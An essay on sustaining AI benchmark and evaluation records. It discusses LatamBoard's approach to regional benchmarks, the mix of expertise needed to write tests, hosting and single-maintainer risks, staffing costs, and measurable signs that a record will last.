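Collecting published results doesn't help if nobody has written the test. LatamBoard, a website for Latin American benchmarks, is meant to address this. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that identifies crop pests. If its developers trained it on European or North American photographs, it may misidentify the insects on a Colombian coffee farm, and the farmer won't know without a local test.

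LatamBoard sorts benchmarks by task, then by profession or subject, then by the regional variety of the language, so a test of whether a model can extract information from Chilean medical records would have its own category. Anyone could rerun the test when a new model appears.

Writing such a test takes four kinds of skill. A doctor knows which answers are correct, a machine-learning engineer turns that knowledge into a scoring rule, a statistician chooses representative cases, and a software developer makes the test run reliably. Few people can do all four. Daniel and colleagues call this the Access Problem and argue that spending more on the technical side won't produce more benchmarks as long as doctors and other experts are shut out.

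They are right that volunteers with programming skills can't replace a doctor. But they go too far in treating money as irrelevant, because it could pay a doctor and an engineer to work together. They also don't count how many experts have tried to contribute and given up, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortage the Access Problem explains.

Two regional teams in Hugging Face's application thread had already written tests. An Estonian group offered its own versions of two well-known benchmarks. Hugging Face replied that its system couldn't yet run the custom code one needed, and asked the group to reorganise the other. Another applicant offered 209 questions on Taiwanese law in Traditional Chinese and pointed out that the approved list had nothing similar. These teams had the expertise, but they needed technical help and the host's approval.

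LatamBoard offers contributors recognition and publicity. This may appeal to universities, but a busy doctor has less to gain from it. Daniel and colleagues describe a benchmark as something to build once and use forever, which is too optimistic because medical guidelines change, software breaks and test questions leak. They acknowledge that nobody has yet settled who will maintain the benchmarks or pay to run them.

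### What still needs a custodian

Volunteers and software can do most of the collecting and help with checking, but the remaining work is harder to delegate to them. For checking, Every Eval Ever's software catches badly formatted files, and EvalEval's converter finds conflicting scores.

Someone has to ask evaluators for settings they didn't publish. A volunteer can email them, but a custodian that controls something evaluators want, such as a verified score, is more likely to get an answer. Settling a serious dispute may require rerunning a test, which can cost thousands of dollars when the test is of an agent. Even a correction that costs almost nothing takes someone's time, as the delay at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard showed.

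Hosting is the most obvious weakness. Every Eval Ever, Community Evals and the revived Papers with Code all rely on Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. Having three projects does little to spread the risk if one company can interrupt them all. Ritzert's leaderboard is a set of simple web pages, so another university could host a copy cheaply, but someone would still have to run the system that updates it.

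Small projects can also depend on one person. Codesota's *Benchmarking is fixable* (2026) describes the project's own registry as the work of one person and a small, changing group of contributors. That can be an efficient way to start a record, but the record could end if that person falls ill or takes a new job.

A paid team of two might be enough to review submissions, investigate complaints and look after backups. At the rate in Arcadia Impact's proposal for Inspect Evals, they would cost about £240,000 a year. Rerunning tests would need a separate budget.

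### Signs that a record will last

The number of results is a poor sign of whether a record will last, since one import can add 100,000 of them. The table lists better signs, with the evidence as of early December 2026.

| Sign | What to measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributions | Share of the past year's additions from people outside the core team | Every Eval Ever has co-authors from about 40 institutions, but the share is unknown |
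| Correcting errors | Median time from a report to a corrected entry | Every Eval Ever had no disputes over its data when its paper appeared |
| Checking | Share of results that someone other than the submitter has reproduced | In October, none of 1,108 Community Evals entries had the "verified" badge |
| Loss of a key person | Whether someone else can run the whole system | One person checked results for the revived Papers with Code at launch |
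| Loss of a sponsor | Whether another institution has restored the record from a copy | Untested for Every Eval Ever, Community Evals and the revived Papers with Code |

Outside contributions matter most when they continue after a project's first paper. How quickly a project corrects errors is a good test of upkeep, because someone has to read each report, understand it and act. A project could measure this now by planting a few harmless errors in a test copy and asking its maintainers to handle the reports as usual.

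The Protein Data Bank survived the loss of its original host after 28 years, but a young project could test much earlier whether it would survive such a loss. Once a year, a second institution could take a complete copy of the record, put it online without the original host's help, add one new result and correct an old one. If it couldn't do this within a few weeks, the maintainers would know what to fix while the original was still running.
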